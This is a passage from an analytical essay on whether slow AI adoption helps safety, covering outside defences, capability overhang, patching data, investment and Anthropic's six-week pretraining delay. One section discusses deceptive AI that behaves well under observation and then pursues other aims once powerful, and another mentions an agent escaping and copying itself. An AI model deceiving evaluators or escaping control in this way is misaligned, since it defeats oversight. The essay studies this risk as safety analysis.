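They also reply that the main protection against both misuse and misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developer's or user's intentions) should lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the harmful part of the plan may be in the attacker's other software. Training the model to refuse such requests would either block honest users or miss careful criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would focus on screening orders for the necessary materials.

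The Australian case partly supports them. The weakness was in the government's portal, and a human intruder might have found it. Fixing it protects the portal against both people and AI systems, whatever their aims.

But outside defences offer little help against harms that happen inside the developer, such as someone stealing a model's weights or a model sabotaging the research that produces its successor. Screening orders for biological materials also works badly if even one supplier doesn't do it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. A handful of people could attempt one, so the risk depends far more on gaps in the defences than on how widely businesses adopt AI.

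According to the same reply, slow adoption by institutions "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". That is too strong as a general rule, because institutions often hold back when a product is unreliable. But it is a good point about low-threshold harms. The fact that most hospitals have not yet bought an AI system is almost no evidence of what one skilled person could do with it.

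### Systems that behave well during trials

The most serious objection to the filter is that it catches only systems that fail openly. A deceptive system could behave well in minor roles because people were watching it, then act on other aims once it had more power.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers build 100 systems. Ninety are safe, eight are unsafe in ways that show up in ordinary work, and two are deceptive. The trials catch 95% of the openly unsafe systems and none of the deceptive ones, so on average 92.4 systems pass, of which 2.4 are unsafe. The trials have reduced the share of unsafe systems from 10% to 2.6%, but the share of those unsafe systems that are deceptive has risen from a fifth to five sixths. A long record of good behaviour has also made people more willing to trust the systems that passed, including the two deceptive ones.

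Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of deception an engineering problem. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and point out that developers now test for it. Better AI can help detect deception as well as commit it, and people can examine the inside of a model in ways they cannot examine a human mind. They also don't rely on any single defence.

Slow public adoption could also give a deceptive system more chances to expose itself before it reached an important position. If the system had a one in 10,000 chance of giving itself away in each task, its chance of getting through 100,000 tasks undetected would be e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. This calculation assumes, however, that somebody notices every slip and that the system is equally likely to slip whether or not people are watching. A capable deceiver would be most careful when watched. A developer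 may also not give a new model a long run of minor tasks first, because the model can start helping to build the next one within weeks.

The AI Futures Project expects outside controls to work while AI is roughly as capable as people, but to fail later. It compares the problem to espionage. An intelligence agency needs good computer security, but it also has to make sure that its staff are not working for the enemy, because passwords will not stop a skilled insider forever. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. If they are right, supervisors should usually be able to keep up. Most of the dispute comes from this disagreement about future capability, which adoption data cannot settle.

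### Where the two sides agree

Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept the objection in a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, published in Asterisk in November 2025. Both teams agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. They recommend treating every system as possibly misaligned and giving none enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also say that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as data centres and technology companies as well as nuclear weapons.

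This is hard to reconcile with confidence that early tests will expose dangerous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could respond that ordinary work is a longer and more realistic test than a laboratory evaluation, and that people should limit a system's power even after it passes. This is reasonable, but it depends on the limits people impose. Slow adoption keeps those limits in place longer in hospitals and banks, but an AI company can remove its own limits at any time.

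Both teams also want companies to report safety incidents to outsiders quickly. Ten months after the teams published the statement, Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an email to its public inbox.

They still disagree about how seriously to take the worst case. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a control failure by even a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" might be catastrophic, for example if an AI agent escaped and copied itself. But they class catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero and that research could settle the question. The AI Futures Project replies that predicting a covid pandemic in early 2020 also required assumptions, and that waiting for certainty would have been a mistake.

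## What else slow adoption does to safety

Even when a danger depends on wide adoption, delay helps only if someone uses the time to prepare and the delay doesn't create new problems. Slow adoption can leave people with little practice using strong models, give attackers a lead over defenders, and keep faults from being found until late. It may also reduce the money that pays for AI development, which could slow down the AI companies.

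### Capability overhang

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing AI models can do and what people use them for. It grows when models improve faster than people adopt them. If the barriers to adoption then fall suddenly, as they did for video calls in 2020, people start with much stronger systems than the ones they had turned down.

METR's time horizon for AI models doubles about every 3.6 months, so over a lag of *L* months the length of task they can do grows by a factor of

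2^(*L*/3.6)

| Lag | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 6 months | About 3 times |
| 1 year | About 10 times |
| 2 years | About 100 times |

Suppose a hospital turns down a model that can do four-hour tasks, and a year later adopts one that can do 40-hour tasks. If its staff had used the first model, they would have checked its work every half-day and learned where it tends to go wrong, but instead they begin by handing over a week's work at a time.

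This arithmetic assumes that the trend lasts the whole year and applies to the hospital's work, much of which depends on judgement. It also assumes that the hospital goes straight to the newest model. If it spends a year approving one version and then uses it, it gets last year's model and there is no jump. A constant lag causes no jump either, because the hospital goes through the same steps as everyone else, only later.

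The late adopter also never uses a stronger model than it would have had without the delay. It only has less practice, which it can partly make up for by learning from earlier users. So the overhang is a drawback of delay, but mostly for organisations that wait a long time and then change everything at once. They could avoid much of it by starting with small tasks, however capable the model is.

### Slow defenders

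Friction is more harmful when it slows defenders but not attackers. A hospital or government office needs budgets, approvals and tests before it installs new security software, while a criminal can try a new model the day it is released. The best evidence comes from software flaws, because researchers can measure how quickly defenders patch them and attackers exploit them.

Attackers have become much faster. In 2018, the first attack using a flaw came an average of 63 days after the release of a patch (a correction for the flaw), according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024, the average was one day before the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant, puts the 2025 average at seven days before. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed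 serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

Defenders have become slower to fix security flaws that attackers are already using. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers flaws on the US government's list of these. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that organisations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. Exploiting flaws became the most common way into a network and was the starting point for 31% of breaches.

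In 2018 an organisation that took 43 days to patch a flaw would have finished about three weeks before the average attack. In 2025 it would have been exposed for about seven weeks. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of flaws and a few very early attacks can pull down an average.

Defenders may have done at least as much work as before, because Verizon also found that the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix. An organisation that fixed 38 out of 100 one year and 39 out of 150 the next would have fixed one more, but its share would have fallen from 38% to 26%. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied the patching data and benefits from this message because it sells security software, but the numbers are consistent with the claim.

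None of this shows that AI caused the change. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that Verizon's data end in late 2025, before the boom in using AI to find flaws. Kutscher does not think breaches in 2025 were the direct result of AI, and blames the vast majority on ordinary human and organisational failures. Attackers used AI that year, but mostly for familiar methods. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware Verizon observed involved uncommon techniques.

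The figures also give little evidence that hospitals are especially exposed to this kind of attack. In health care, 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, compared with 34% in education and 38% in manufacturing. Verizon warns that such differences may partly reflect different reporting rules.

An AI tool that finds 1,000 flaws in a hospital's software makes the hospital safer only once somebody installs the corrections, and installation was already the slow part in 2025. In this case, faster adoption would very probably improve safety. The strongest counter-argument is that AI can help defenders more than attackers, as it did with HAWK, but nobody was using HAWK yet, so there was nothing to patch.

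### Faults that only wide use reveals

Some faults are too rare to appear in a small trial. Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate until hospitals used it, and a blackout in San Francisco exposed a weakness in Waymo's cars when they were already carrying the public. Slow adoption delays the discovery of these faults. It can also erode skills, as it did among American reactor builders.

Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in every million uses. On average, the first mistake will take 100 days to appear if people use the model 10,000 times a day, and one day if they use it a million times a day. In 100 days, METR's time horizon would nearly double, so developers might already have built a stronger model with the same fault.

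However, slower adoption means the fault does less harm while engineers repair it. If the repair takes 30 days, the model will make about another 30 dangerous mistakes at the higher level of use, but only 0.3 on average at the lower one. Rapid adoption reveals the fault sooner by exposing far more people to it. That is a reasonable trade if the fault produces wrong answers that users can easily correct, but a terrible one if it could kill many people at once.

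Slow official adoption can also hide the experience people are already getting with AI. Verizon found that 67% of people who used AI services on their employer's devices did so through accounts the employer did not control. Unauthorised AI use was the third most common careless or accidental act by staff in its monitoring data, and source code was the material they most often uploaded. An employer that has not officially adopted AI is unlikely to hear about the mistakes these employees notice, although the AI developer may.

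The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before companies used it to help build its successor. This would give people time to find faults before the riskiest use began, but only if enough of them were using the model, so slow public adoption would make the rule less effective.

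### Sales and investment

Customers' reluctance could slow research inside AI companies by leaving less money for chips, but there is little sign of this so far. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, which would bring it to $82 billion by the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts counted $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic alone by July. The two counts may not define revenue in the same way, but sales clearly did not stall.

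Spending is far higher, however. Figures Fortune published in October 2026 imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for the year, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure is more than seven times the revenue Todd counted. Some of the spending is for things other than AI, and these companies have other income, but much of it makes sense only if customers use a lot more AI in future.

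Investors have begun to doubt this. An index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the sharp fall of 5 November to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Only the worry about returns has much to do with adoption. Leading developers could evidently still raise money, as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that two weeks after that fall Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record.

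If investment did fall, the effect on development might be modest. In Ajeya Cotra's simple model of AI progress, better methods now account for three quarters of progress and additional computing power for the rest. If companies stopped adding computing power, progress would slow by a quarter, so a year's worth would take 16 months. The true effect would probably be larger, because researchers also need computing power to find better methods.

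Weak sales could even speed up research in the short run, since a company can run experiments on chips its customers don't need. The AI Futures Project relies on the same trade-off when it suggests a law that would slow research by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers. A company short of money might also cut safety research first, because it brings in little revenue. So a fall in investment would probably provide some extra time for safety work eventually, but it is an unreliable way to get it.

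### Six weeks, or three days

Delaying one step of development can postpone danger by much less than the length of the delay. For its next model, for example, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" for a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted it.

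In December 2026 Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimate that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its modelling slightly understates the effect.

The estimate comes from the group's simulation of AI progress. An earlier version, which AI Futures Project described in December 2025, first predicts when AI will take over all of a developer's programming, then when it will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally how fast it will improve itself after that. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different assumptions about factors such as the supply of chips and how quickly good ideas run out. They measure a policy's effect by how much it changes the date a given ability arrives.

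A six-week delay sets progress back by only a few days because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the delayed model starts from better methods. They mainly lose the help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. Going without it for 42 days would lose them about 2.5 days of progress if it would have made research 6% faster than the current model does, and about ten days if it would have made research 25% faster. This calculation is much simpler than the group's, but it shows how heavily the answer depends on how useful the next model would have been.

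Delaying the use of each new model in research has a larger effect. Using the same group's simulation, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait for each model would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

These results all depend on one simulation, so they are not independent evidence. The group admits that many of the simulation's inputs are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable inputs in it and offers an alternative model with eight. The figure of two to three days is best read as "far less than six weeks". It could also be too high for the world as a whole, since a competitor might reach the same abilities first.

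### Postponing and preparing

The estimate of two to three days measures only how long a danger is postponed, and leaves out any preparation for it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on the most advanced models to projects such as alignment. If 100 people do this for six weeks, they will do as much work as one person would in nearly 12 years, which could matter much more than three extra days.

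In a hypothetical case, a safeguard takes 600 person-weeks to build and the danger is 30 weeks away. Ten people would finish 30 weeks late, and delaying the danger by three days would hardly help. Twenty people would finish on time without any delay. Real safety research does not divide this neatly among people, and some of it may be impossible until the more capable model exists.

The delay also protects Anthropic against theft more than the estimate suggests. Nobody can steal the next model's weights before the company has trained it, so the delay postpones that risk by the full six weeks or more. Amodei named better security for the weights as one of the two main reasons for the delay. Outsiders can't easily check whether the company uses the time well. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for the later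 stages of their training.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about earlier slowdowns at AI companies, telling Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the additional time for serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing". Sam Altman has talked about pacing AI so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Six weeks is not long for that, since the median organisation in Verizon's data took about that long to fix a single flaw that attackers were already using.

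The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in AI development, when the work is more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. Slow adoption mostly provides time now, while models are weaker. However, the group notes that early time may be more valuable if companies guard their models badly, because competitors have less to steal or copy at that stage.
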